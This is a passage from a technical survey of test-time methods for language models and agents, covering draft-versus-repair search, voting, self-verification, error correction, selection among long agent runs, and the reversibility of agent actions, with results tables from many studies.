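A system can combine both methods. In another version of the Lean experiment, GPT-5.4 wrote a fresh translation in each round, repaired it once if Lean rejected it, and kept the best result so far. On miniF2F this scored 55.6 with an average of 8.04 drafts, compared with 45.2 for eight fresh drafts. Like the result for GPT-4 on APPS, this favours many starting points with one repair each.

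*Code Repair with LLMs gives an Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff* (Tang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) introduces REx, a method that decides before each attempt whether to repair an existing program or write a new one. It is designed to balance repairing the most promising program against trying less explored ones. It treats a blank program as one of the options, and "repairing" the blank means writing a program from scratch.

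For each program, REx keeps an estimate of the chance that the next repair will pass every test. The estimate is a probability distribution:

Beta(1 + Ch, 1 + C(1 − h) + N)

Here h is the share of tests that the program passes, N is the number of failed attempts to repair it, and C controls how much the test results count. The average of this distribution is (1 + Ch) / (2 + C + N). With C = 20, the average for a program that passes 80% of the tests starts at 0.77 and falls to 0.33 after 30 failed repairs. For a program that passes 20%, it starts at 0.23. For the blank program, REx leaves out the terms with C, so the average is 1 / (2 + N), which falls from 0.50 to 0.14 after five failed drafts.

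REx draws a random value from each program's distribution and repairs the program with the highest draw, rather than the one with the highest average. This technique is called Thompson sampling. Promising programs therefore get most of the attempts, but every program, including the blank one, has some chance of being chosen. The process ends when a program passes all the tests or, in one set of software verification tasks, when a solver accepts the answer.

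Tang and colleagues compared REx with fixed schedules of drafting and repair. With GPT-4, REx needed about half as many model calls on competition-level APPS problems and between a half and a fifth as many on the verification tasks. It did not reduce calls on introductory APPS problems, and when many calls were allowed, it solved only slightly more problems than the alternatives. The best fixed schedule varied by task even with the same model, so model strength alone could not determine it. More starting drafts helped on visual puzzles and verification, while fewer drafts and more repair worked better on APPS.

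REx uses only the number of tests a program passes, so it cannot distinguish a program with one small fault from one that needs a complete rewrite. *Make Every Expansion Count* (Sharony, Greenberg and colleagues, October 2026) introduced CodeTriage, which uses more of the feedback. The repair model first proposes several edits in words. A separate model with 0.6 billion parameters then takes the test output, the diagnosis and each proposed edit, and predicts how many more steps a fix will take. The system carries out the most promising edit first.

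On 5,001 sets of recorded repairs, CodeTriage needed an average of 11.5 attempts to find a fix, compared with 14.6 for the best alternative. Its average rose by 16% without the test output and diagnosis, and by 22% without the text of the edits. The content of feedback can therefore help a system choose which repair to try, even though Verma found that it did not help small models write repairs.

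CodeTriage's advantage was much smaller with 11 repair models that had not supplied its training data. With a limit of 16 attempts, it solved 84.8% of problems and REx solved 83.8%. Sharony and colleagues started each search from a single program and compared only ways of repairing it, so CodeTriage never had to decide when to abandon that program and write a new one.

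## Judging and rewriting answers in models of different strength

The code studies used test results for much of their checking. An agent that can run a tool call only once has to rely on a model's own ability to notice, locate and repair a mistake. Researchers have measured these skills in models of many sizes, but mostly on maths, science and general-knowledge questions, without tools.

Some of the results may not apply to tool calls. A maths problem contains everything the model needs, and the answer is usually one number or formula. A tool call has to match the tool's documentation and the earlier steps of the task. A model can catch some mistakes by comparing the call with those texts, but others depend on facts it has not yet looked up. Voting is also harder when calls contain free text, such as search queries.

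### Refinement, selection and voting at equal cost

A model could instead use the tokens for refinement or selection to generate more independent answers and take a majority vote. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) tested seven methods against this voting baseline on the 1.5-, 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. The test questions were 150 school word problems from GSM8K and 150 competition problems from MATH-500.

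Mirzaei counted every token the models wrote, including criticisms and verdicts. Each model also wrote 16 independent answers per question, and Mirzaei used random subsets of these to measure how accuracy and token use changed with the number of votes. Mirzaei then compared each method with voting that used the same number of tokens as that method did on average.

The 7B model ran only four of the methods, so there were 36 comparisons. No method was significantly better than voting. Ten results were significantly worse, all from methods in which the model judged or rewrote its own answers, but only two of them stayed significant after a stricter correction for multiple comparisons. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about five points or more, so it does not rule out smaller benefits.

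For selection, the model wrote eight answers and picked the best. Mirzaei also took a majority vote over the same eight answers, so the two methods differed only in how the final answer was chosen. For refinement, the model criticised and rewrote one answer three times. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Model and questions | Single draft | Refinement | Selection | Vote on the same eight |
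|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 72.0 | 72.0 | 71.3 | 79.3 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 47.3 | 47.3 | 46.7 | 58.0 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 83.3 | 83.3 | 84.0 | 89.3 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 61.3 | 58.7 | 52.0 | 69.3 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 88.7 | 88.7 | 90.7 | 92.7 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 71.3 | 72.7 |

Voting beat selection by 8.0 and 11.3 points at 1.5B but by only 2.0 and 1.3 points at 7B, where neither difference was significant. The largest gap was 17.3 points at 3B, so voting's advantage did not shrink steadily with model size.

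The 7B model caught up mainly because its choice matched the vote more often. The two differed on 32 of the 300 questions, compared with 85 for the 1.5B model. When they differed and exactly one was right, the model's choice was right at most a third of the time at every model size. The smallest model also picked the first answer it was given about three-quarters of the time.

A limit of 1,024 tokens per answer cut off some long MATH-500 solutions, which hurts a single draft more than a vote. At 7B, selection scored 2.4 points below voting with equal compute over all 150 questions, but 2.7 points above it on the 109 questions where every method and every voting sample produced a readable answer. However, this subset leaves out many of the longer and harder problems.

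Refinement never scored higher than a single draft. At 7B parameters, it scored 3.6 and 6.3 points below voting with the same compute, and a version of Reflexion that always retried scored 5.5 and 10.1 points below it.

The scores somewhat resemble the reversal that Liao and colleagues reported. Refinement beat selection at 1.5B and selection beat refinement at 7B, but refinement led by only one question on each benchmark, and selection by only three and seven. The 3B results were mixed. Selection also produced between a quarter and two-thirds more tokens than refinement. Voting beat both at every size, so the choice between them matters less when a program can compare answers exactly.

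### A check that never rejected an answer

In Mirzaei's standard version of Reflexion, the model itself decides whether to retry. The 1.5B model approved its first answer to all 300 questions, so it never retried. Its scores looked efficient, but they measured only its first answer to each question.

The 3B model approved its first answer to 77% of the GSM8K questions and 31% of the MATH-500 questions. When Mirzaei made the 1.5B model retry three times even if it had approved its answer, it scored 5.0 points below voting on GSM8K and 9.0 points below on MATH-500, with equal compute. A tool-using agent could also approve its first calls too readily without developers noticing, so they should record how often its check rejects a call.

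### Detecting, locating and correcting errors

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (January 2026) treats detecting an error, locating it and correcting it as separate skills. Three models answered 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems, then reviewed their wrong answers. In the test with a hint, the model first guessed which step was wrong, then used that guess to revise its answer.

| | DeepSeek | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Haiku |
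|---|---|---|---|
| First-attempt accuracy | 94.0% | 66.4% | 70.4% |
| Wrong answers | 30 | 168 | 148 |
| Detected as wrong | 17 (56.7%) | 137 (81.5%) | 15 (10.1%) |
| Corrected in one revision | 5 (16.7%) | 45 (26.8%) | 43 (29.1%) |
| Corrected with its own hint | 8 (26.7%) | 26 (15.5%) | 19 (12.8%) |
| Corrected within three rounds | 6 (20.0%) | 114 (67.9%) | 90 (60.8%) |

The paper calls the strongest model's lower correction rate the "accuracy-correction paradox". DeepSeek's rate is based on only 30 errors, and its 95% confidence interval, 6 to 35%, overlaps those of the other two models. Three more corrections would have raised it to GPT-3.5's rate. The difference after three rounds is much clearer, but some of those corrections may have come from solving the problem again rather than revising the first answer. The experiment did not compare revision with fresh attempts.

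The number of errors a model detected did not predict how many it corrected. Claude 3 Haiku detected 15 of its errors but corrected 43, so it must have corrected at least 28 answers it had accepted under the detection prompt. GPT-3.5 detected most of its errors but corrected only about a quarter. Hints lowered the correction rate for these two models and raised it for DeepSeek, although the paper's text describes the hints as harmful for all three.

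The experiment tested only wrong answers, so it does not show how often the models would reject right answers or make them wrong. The gain formula gives the number of right answers each model could spoil without a net loss. That limit is 45 of 332 (13.6%) for GPT-3.5 and 5 of 470 (1.1%) for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's limit is lower mainly because it had so few errors to fix. Even at GPT-3.5's correction rate, it would have corrected only eight.

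### Whether stronger models' errors are harder to fix

The paper attributes the paradox to strong models making deeper errors, but the evidence for this may be unreliable because the models labelled their own error types. A better test is to compare models on the same errors, and on their own errors once these have been identified.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, gave different models the same errors. Each error appeared either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. A model that corrects the error only in the user's message has the necessary knowledge but does not apply it to its own text. Tsui measures this as a blind spot:

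blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's) / (accuracy when the error is the user's)

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 models without reasoning training. On altered GSM8K solutions, it was 97% for Llama 3.1 8B and 69% for Llama 3.3 70B. On solutions with real model errors, it was 89% for the 8B model and 32% for the 70B model. The larger Llama was therefore better at correcting the same errors in its own text, although the two models also come from different releases.

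Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. For models without reasoning training, adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Refinement systems often show the model its draft in a new prompt, which is closer to presenting it as the user's text, so they may avoid some of the blind spot. But most natural errors would remain. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8% of them.

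In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, with 3 to 120 billion parameters, on their own errors. The models answered 540 questions in numbered steps. In one experiment, the system told the model when its final answer was wrong. The model then identified the first faulty step, the system deleted that step and everything after it, and the model continued from there. This process could repeat up to ten times.

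On the three sets of maths problems with free-form answers, Llama models corrected 26% of their errors at 3B, 28% at 8B and 39% at 70B. Qwen2.5 models corrected 19% at 7B, 34% at 14B and 27% at 32B. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models corrected 45% at 20B and 50% at 120B. These figures leave out the multiple-choice questions, where learning that an answer is wrong makes it easier to guess the right one.

The correction rate therefore did not generally fall as models grew. Larger models may make errors that are harder to correct, but in this test they were good enough at correction to make up for it. They were also better at locating errors. Llama 3B picked a step after the first mistake in 49% of cases, and Llama 70B did so in 33%. For Qwen2.5, the share fell from 66% at 7B to 31% at 32B. Restarting before the first mistake was 2.7 times as likely to succeed as restarting after it. Samanta and colleagues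 used three Claude models instead of people to mark the mistakes, and all three agreed in 68% of cases.

### Telling a model what to fix

A model told only that its answer is wrong must still find the fault. *REFINEBENCH* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared revision with and without more specific feedback. It has 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including law, maths and the humanities, and each problem has a checklist of about ten items on average. GPT-4.1 graded the answers, and an answer passed only if it met every item. The study tested 34 models over up to five versions of each answer.

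Unguided revision, in which the model chose what to change and when to stop, changed pass rates by between −2.5 and +2.6 points among the models reported in detail. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored highest, rose from 29.5% to 31.3%. Guided revision showed the model which checklist items its last answer had failed.

| Model | First answer (%) | Fifth version, unguided (%) | Fifth version, guided (%) |
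|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5B | 0.5 | 0.2 | 22.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 30.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7 | 4.6 | 69.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.1 | 5.8 | 64.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 91.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 79.0 |

Guidance helped every model, but the smallest gained least. Among larger models, a higher first score did not always lead to a higher final one. DeepSeek-R1 started almost 20 points below GPT-5 and finished more than 12 points above it.

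The main difficulty was identifying what to fix. Lee and colleagues also gave two models the full checklist without marking the failed items. By the fifth version, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 75.8% and Llama 3.1 70B 48.2%. When models received feedback on only half of the items, they fixed most of the faults in that half but struggled with the other half.

These gains are probably an upper limit for tool use. The feedback came from the same checklist used for grading, and the researchers wrote many of these checklists from reference answers, so an item could reveal part of the answer. The checklists in RubricRefine give weaker guidance, because the model writes and applies them itself.

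### Whether self-verification improves with size

A check can fail by accepting wrong answers or by rejecting right ones. Recall is the share of wrong answers that a model rejects, and specificity is the share of right answers that it accepts. These rates also give an estimate of choice accuracy. Suppose a judge labels one right and one wrong draft separately, its two verdicts are independent, and it chooses at random when both get the same label. Then:

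q = (recall + specificity) / 2

The table applies this formula to the first checks in the study by Samanta and colleagues. The last column shows each model's accuracy gain, in points, from up to ten rounds of unstructured refinement, averaged over all 540 questions.

| Model | Recall (%) | Specificity (%) | Estimated q (%) | Gain from refinement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 77 | 43 | 60 | +3.0 |
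| Llama 8B | 59 | 77 | 68 | −0.6 |
| Llama 70B | 42 | 91 | 67 | +0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15 | 95 | 55 | +1.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 21 | 97 | 59 | +1.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 43 | 95 | 69 | 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 85 | 89 | 87 | +14.8 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 88 | 92 | 90 | +19.8 |

Estimated choice accuracy mostly rose with model size within each family, but for different reasons. Larger Llama models accepted more right answers but missed more errors, while larger Qwen models caught more errors. Rewording the check so that models answered separate questions about the facts and calculations before giving a verdict raised Qwen2.5 14B's recall from 21% to 52% but lowered Llama 3B's from 77% to 54%.

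Better judging did not lead to larger gains from refinement in the Llama and Qwen models. The GPT-OSS models gained much more, but they gave their first answers with their usual reasoning stage turned off. Some of their improvement may have come from reasoning normally in later steps.

In the researchers' step-by-step method, specificity also fell with each round, so right answers still in the loop were increasingly likely to be judged wrong. The method corrected 10.8% of the answers that were wrong at first and spoiled 3.9% of those that were right. At those rates, it breaks even when about 73% of first attempts are right.

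Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied judging across 37 models and nine benchmarks. For selection, they used a program that keeps requesting answers until the judge accepts one. They measured the benefit as verifier gain, the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. In a test with 144 pairs of models and up to ten attempts per question, verifier gain predicted the actual improvement well.

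Larger models were more accurate judges overall, but they did not gain more from checking their own answers. Models that were better at solving problems accepted wrong answers from themselves or their own family more often, and those from other families slightly less often. Judges also accepted more wrong answers when the wording resembled their own solutions.

Lu and colleagues suggest that newer reasoning models gain less from a separate check because they already check their work while solving a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek models' answers, but only 1 to 2% of answers from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. This may explain why Song and colleagues found a rising relative gain with older models that had not been trained to check themselves.

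Part of the pattern follows from first-attempt accuracy. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. Its verifier gain is 14.5 points when 40% of the original answers are right and 7.8 points when 80% are right. A strong model checking its own work therefore has less room to improve, even if it judges no worse. The same effect could exaggerate the advantage of judging answers from other model families, because a strong judge often receives answers from weaker models. But this effect cannot explain why strong models accept a larger share of their own wrong answers.

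As in the work of Song and colleagues, checking helped more with logic puzzles than with remembered facts, and it also helped more with maths. A tool call could belong to either group. Checking argument order against documentation is like checking a calculation, but checking a drug code from memory depends on remembered facts.

### Revising from several drafts

A model can also read several independent drafts and write a new answer based on them. *Learning to Refine* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with majority voting over the same four drafts. The models had 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, and the problems came from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a US maths competition.

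Models with at least 14 billion parameters tended to gain more from revision over voting than smaller ones did. Size seemed to matter more than skill at the task. Qwen2.5 32B beat voting by 3.1 points on the 2024 problems, although it solved fewer than a fifth of them with a single draft. A 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved 54.4% with a single draft but averaged 0.8 points below voting when it revised from four drafts. These results support the opposite of the reversal in ReflecTool only if strength means size rather than first-attempt accuracy.

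The threshold at 14B is not sharp. In a separate set of results, revision by Qwen2.5 14B scored 1.5 points below voting on the 2024 problems and tied with it on the 2025 problems. The researchers averaged 32 runs, but each year's competition has only 30 problems. Revision also used one more model call than voting, which used only the four drafts.

Training gave a smaller model the same skill. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on solutions from larger models, including examples in which the larger models had revised several imperfect drafts. Before training, revision and voting both averaged 39.4% across five maths benchmarks. Afterwards, revision scored 73.6%, compared with 70.5% for voting over four drafts and 71.1% for voting over five.

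The trained model was most useful when few drafts were right. On the 2024 AIME problems, it gave the right answer 60.2% of the time when only one of the four drafts was right, compared with 18.8% for voting. When all four were wrong, it was right 5.9% of the time. The same method could combine the right date from one draft of a hotel booking with the right number of guests from another, though Wang and colleagues did not test tool calls.

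## Long tasks with many tools

An agent that plans a trip or fixes a bug may make dozens of tool calls before anyone can tell whether it has succeeded. The methods in the earlier sections can then apply to the whole run, which serves as the draft. In refinement, the agent reviews a run and either continues it or starts again with notes from the first attempt. In selection, the agent makes several complete runs and a judge picks one.

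### When the draft is a whole run

Small error rates add up over a long run. If an agent has a 98% chance of getting each call right, and any wrong call ruins the task, it completes a 30-call task 55% of the time. At 99%, it succeeds 74% of the time. Real agents recover from some mistakes, so the true effect is smaller. But mistakes also stay in the history, which grows with every call.

Whole runs are expensive to produce. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports that one run of an agent operating a desktop computer with GPT-5 took an average of 15 minutes and cost $0.72, while choosing among ten finished runs cost only $0.03. Each run also needs its own copy of the starting environment, so choosing among whole runs does not suit tasks whose actions have lasting effects.

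Whole runs are also hard to compare. Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* that several runs together are too long for a model to read at once, while the final answers alone leave out most of the evidence. They had another agent inspect the runs piece by piece, which raised average scores by up to 5.3 points over other ways of combining runs.

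Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues instead condensed the record of each run. A model looked at the screen before and after each action and wrote down what had changed, and a judge compared these descriptions to choose a run. On 361 desktop tasks, GPT-5 Mini succeeded 49.8% of the time with a single run. Choosing among ten runs raised this to 60.2% when the judge compared descriptions and 56.0% when it compared screenshots alone. An earlier judge that scored each run separately reached 50.4%.

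### One pool of tools for every task

Most agent benchmarks give the agent only the tools that suit their own tasks. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) introduced General AgentBench, which pools the tools from seven existing benchmarks. Its 496 tasks cover web search, coding, reasoning over long documents, and tool use in settings such as customer service. The agent sees 301 tools for every task and must work out which it needs.

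All ten models scored lower with the pooled tools than with the original ones, by a relative 7 to 31%. GPT-5's average fell from 60.9 to 47.1, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell only from 48.4 to 45.0. This cut GPT-5's lead over Sonnet from 12.5 points to 2.1, so a model's rank with a few suitable tools may not hold with hundreds.

The extra tools seem to do more harm by distracting the agent than by lengthening the prompt. On the customer-service tasks, about 40% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's calls went to tools from other benchmarks. Cutting the list of tools from 42,000 tokens to 24,000 only raised the model's score on tool-use tasks from 34.8% to 35.5%.

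### Longer runs stop helping

Li and colleagues then gave five of the models more computation. In sequential scaling, whenever the agent tried to finish, the system prompted it to continue in the same run until the history reached a set length. The agent started each task from the beginning for each length tested.

Qwen3-235B shows the typical pattern on search tasks. It answered 5.1% of the questions with a history limit of 64,000 tokens, 12.6% at 80,000, 14.6% at 96,000, 20.1% at 112,000 and 18.1% at 128,000. Li and colleagues define the scaling plateau as the last length at which an increase still brings a statistically significant gain, which was 112,000 tokens here. The final increase did not reliably help, but a drop of two points, or about four questions, is too small to show that it did harm.

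Other declines were much larger. On tool-use tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 48.9% at the shortest length to 30.3% at the longest. DeepSeek-R1 rose from 36.2% to 47.7% on the same tasks, then fell to 43.3%. Many individual tasks switched between right and wrong as the length changed. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to the growing history, which can lead an agent away from a correct answer, and partly to chance, because each length used a new run.

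Better feedback reduced the decline but did not prevent it. In one test, GPT-5 checked the agent's work and the agent revised its approach. Qwen3-235B's coding score fell from a peak of 27.7% to 18.4% without this feedback and from 28.0% to 23.1% with it, so the loss was about half as large. Gemini 2.5 Flash's loss on tool-use tasks shrank from 18.6 points to 11.7. Having the agent summarise its progress before each turn did not prevent the decline either.

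These results concern longer interaction, not the refinement of a draft call before it runs. An agent that continues a run makes further calls, which can change a file or booking that was already correct. The plateau therefore doesn't show that reviewing a proposed call is useless. Even the version with GPT-5's feedback was only partly like refinement, because the agent kept acting in the same environment.

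Forcing an agent to continue may also do more harm than letting it continue. *SWE-Master* (2026) raised a trained coding agent's turn limit from 25 to 150 and found that the extra turns helped it explore the software and test its changes. An agent with a higher limit can still stop when it has finished, whereas the agents in General AgentBench had to keep going.

### Correct runs that the judge misses

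In parallel scaling, the agent attempts each task several times from the start. Going from one run to four raised coverage by about 50% in relative terms. Li and colleagues tested three ways of choosing a result, and all three generally scored below coverage.

Pairwise comparison is the closest of the three to selection in practice. The model compares two runs, keeps the better one and compares it with the next, until one remains. The table shows success rates averaged over the four task types, weighted equally.

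| Model | Single run (%) | Coverage of four runs (%) | Run chosen in pairs (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.3 | 42.6 | 34.7 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.3 | 42.9 | 33.6 | 9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 30.6 | 44.5 | 32.9 | 12 |
| Qwen3-Next | 31.7 | 46.0 | 38.7 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 36.0 | 54.9 | 40.6 | 14 |

The models gained between a sixth and a half of what a perfect judge could have added. They gained least on tool-use tasks. Averaged over the five models, coverage on these tasks rose from 52.3% to 66.4%, but the chosen run was right only 52.2% of the time, so three extra runs and three comparisons did not improve accuracy.

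Voting came closer to coverage on average, but much of that result would not carry over to real use. For coding and customer service, Li and colleagues counted a task as solved if most of the runs passed the benchmark's own tests, which a deployed agent would not have. The vote compared the agents' answers only on the search and reasoning tasks.

In self-choice, the model judged each run separately as correct or wrong. Li and colleagues scored these judgments only on runs that were correct, so the score shows how often the model recognises a correct run but not how often it accepts a wrong one. A model that approved every run would score perfectly. The score therefore cannot show how often the agent would have ended up with a correct run.

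The same problem affects the comparison with an outside judge. With four runs, GPT-5's judgments scored lower than the model's own in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task type. On search tasks, GPT-5's judgments averaged 12% and the models' own averaged 21%. Li and colleagues suggest that models find their own work easier to assess because it follows familiar reasoning. But GPT-5 may have been stricter, and this measure penalises a judge for rejecting correct runs without crediting it for rejecting wrong ones. Lu and colleagues found earlier that strong models accept too many of their own wrong answers, which self-choice would not detect.

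### Whether stronger models choose better

In General AgentBench, the gap was no smaller for stronger models. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest single-run score of the five models and the widest gap. However, the other four scored within three points of one another, and the test did not include GPT-5 or Claude, so the models tested covered a narrow range of strength.

*Mid-Harness* (Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test, using three sizes of one model family on command-line tasks. It also compares selection directly with refinement. For selection, the agent made three runs, and the same model picked one through a tournament based on *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026). For refinement, the model summarised its first run and used the summary to guide a second.

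| Tasks solved (%) | 4B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single run | 38.8 | 50.0 | 71.1 |
| Refinement, two runs | 41.5 | 55.1 | 72.8 |
| Selection, three runs | 34.7 | 55.1 | 73.5 |
| Coverage of three runs | 57.1 | 69.4 | 82.7 |

This is the same reversal that Liao and colleagues reported for clinical agents. Refinement led by 6.8 points at 4B, the methods tied at 9B, and selection led by 0.7 points at 27B. The evidence is much stronger at 4B, where selection did worse than a single run, than at 27B, where selection had only a small lead and used an extra run.

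The gap between coverage and selection shrank from 22 points at 4B to 14 at 9B and 9 at 27B, but the largest model also had less room to improve. Selection captured 26% of the possible improvement at 9B and 21% at 27B, so the 27B model did not make better use of its candidates than the 9B model. The 4B model's judgments appear to have been too poor to use.

The desktop tasks show a similar pattern. With four runs each, the gap was 8.2 points for GPT-5 and 11.2 for GPT-5 Mini, but selection captured about 32% and 39% of the possible gain, respectively. A recent open model also gained little from choosing among its own runs. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports improvements of 1.1 to 2.4 points on three sets of software-repair tasks, with three runs per task.

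Selection gained more from extra runs than refinement did from extra rounds. In Kang and colleagues' tests of the 9B model, selection rose to 59.2% with seven runs, while refinement scored 55.1%, 56.5% and 55.8% after one, two and three rounds. Liao and colleagues saw the same difference when they increased the number of candidates and rewrites for clinical agents.

### When to revise and how to choose

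An earlier study looked at the details of both methods with a single model. The OPPO AI Agent Team (2025), in *Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents*, tested GPT-4.1 on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web searches and work with files. One question is worth about 0.6 points. The agent scored 55.8% without extra computation, and the team compared four ways of sampling, each with a width of four:

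- Choosing among complete runs scored 63.0%.
- Choosing among candidate actions at every step scored 58.8%.
- Beam search, which keeps the two most promising partial runs and extends them, scored 57.0%.
- A more varied form of tree search scored 55.8%, the same as the unaided agent.

The last two methods depend on a judge that can recognise a promising run before it has finished. The team attributes the methods' weak results to unreliable judgments of unfinished runs. On the hardest questions, choosing at every step scored 38.5% and choosing among complete runs scored 30.8%, a difference of only two questions.

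For revision, the team used a second prompt to generate a summary of the run so far and a reflection on it, which the agent used to plan its next step. With reflection at every step, the agent scored 55.2%, answering one fewer question correctly than the unaided agent. The team then had a judge rate each step and allowed reflection only after low ratings. The agent scored 53.3% with reflection after ratings below 8, 52.1% after ratings below 5, and 56.4% after ratings below 2.

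The team concludes that agents need to know when to reflect. But the best setting solved only one more question than no reflection, and reflecting at every step did better than two of the three selective settings. There is clearer evidence that frequent reflection did not help GPT-4.1. Selection gained more, about 12 questions, but required four complete runs.

The selection method mattered almost as much as the extra runs. With the same width of four, voting on the final answers reached 56.8%, scoring each answer separately reached 59.4%, and list-wise selection, in which the model sees all the answers together, reached 63.0%. Coverage for GPT-4.1 was 69.1%, so list-wise selection achieved just over half of the possible gain. The study used other models only to add variety to the candidates. Using four different models raised coverage to 74.5%, but the study did not test whether the better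 method depends on model strength.

### Spending more only where candidates disagree

Choosing a candidate at each step avoids running the whole task several times. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) makes this argument for software agents, where a single run may involve many calls and long waits. But the agent can get stuck with a poor plan, because every candidate starts from the same history.

Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026) studied this approach with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*. At each step, the model proposed several actions, such as clicking a button or typing a search, and another prompt grouped the ones that meant the same thing. The agent then took the most common action.

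Voting among more candidates soon stopped helping. On WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 web tasks, success rose from 38.8% with one candidate to 43.2% with ten, but was 43.0% with twenty. On Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 longer tasks on real websites, success fell from 22.6% with one candidate to 15.1% with twenty, while token use rose about twentyfold. The researchers suspect that similar actions with different wording split the vote.

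They next added an arbiter, which is another call to the same model to compare the proposed actions and pick one. With five candidates, this raised the success rate on Online-Mind2Web from 20.2% to 27.4%, but on WebArena-Lite only from 42.4% to 42.8%. The arbiter sometimes overruled a correct majority. In one task, nine of ten candidates proposed scrolling down to find a category called "Meat Substitutes". The arbiter chose to click on "Pantry Staples" instead, and the agent failed.

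This pattern was common enough to affect the results. Runs succeeded 46.9% of the time when the arbiter never overruled a strong majority and 35.0% of the time when it did so at least once. Some of this difference may come from harder or longer tasks, which offer more chances for a bad decision.

CATTS, the method that Lee, Erdogan and colleagues propose, calls the arbiter only when the candidates disagree. One version uses the margin between the two most popular actions:

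uncertainty = 1 − (share of votes for the first action − share for the second)

If five candidates split four to one, the margin is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and the uncertainty is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. This is below a threshold of 0.5, so the agent takes the majority's action. If they split three to two, the uncertainty is 0.8, and the arbiter decides. A second version uses entropy, which measures how widely all the votes are spread.

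| Five candidates per step | WebArena-Lite: success (%) | Tokens per task | Online-Mind2Web: success (%) | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 42.4 | 460,000 | 20.2 | 888,000 |
| Arbiter at every step | 42.8 | 442,000 | 27.4 | 960,000 |
| CATTS, margin | 47.9 | 405,000 | 30.0 | 906,000 |
| CATTS, entropy | 45.5 | 409,000 | 32.0 | 922,000 |

The CATTS figures use the threshold that worked best on the same tasks, which makes them somewhat optimistic. Averaged over all seven thresholds, the margin version scored 45.6% on WebArena-Lite, still about three points above voting. The Online-Mind2Web results come from a single run of each method.

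Refining the candidates did not help. Lee, Erdogan and colleagues tested a method that repeatedly combines and rewrites the proposed actions before choosing one. Its best version scored 43.6% on WebArena-Lite with 80 model calls per step, while a single arbiter scored 44.0% with 11. They suggest that further reasoning cannot improve an action much when the missing information is on a web page the agent has not yet seen.

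On WebArena-Lite, CATTS also beat voting when tested with two other models, by 1.8 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and 6.1 points for Qwen3.5-122B at a threshold of 0.5. All three models solved between 34% and 43% of tasks with voting, so these results provide little evidence about the effect of model capability.

The judge's ability can matter more than the number of candidates. Kang and colleagues had a 9B model propose commands and choose one from the list. Doubling the candidates from four to eight raised success only from 49.3% to 51.0%. When GPT-5.6 Sol chose among eight commands from the same 9B model, success reached 68.0%. The smaller model often proposed useful commands that it could not pick out itself.

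## Workflows whose actions cannot be undone

In a live workflow, an agent can rarely make several complete runs and keep the best. Once it has sent a message, paid a bill or deleted a file, that action stands even if a judge later prefers another run.

### What undoing an action requires

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort agents' actions into four classes:

- Idempotent actions, such as reading a file, change nothing.
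- Reversible actions have an exact inverse. An agent that creates a file can delete it again.
- Compensable actions have no exact inverse, but a further action can make the result acceptable, such as cancelling a ticket for a fee or sending a correction after a mistaken email.
- Irreversible actions, such as a settled payment or the deletion of the only copy of some data, have no affordable remedy.

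*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly: a full record of that state exists, the agent can write it back without anyone's help, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the change. Deleting a message that someone has already read fails the last condition. Restoration can also do harm, as in the paper's tests, where putting back a saved copy of a file erased any edits that another writer had made since. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that very few systems can undo outside effects such as payments.

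The model can therefore rewrite a call freely only before it runs, as in the one-run tests of RubricRefine. Afterwards, the agent can only make further calls. If it has booked the wrong hotel nights, the best it can do is cancel and perhaps pay a fee. Zhai and colleagues point out that a more capable model cannot avoid this cost, because it comes from the action, not the planning.

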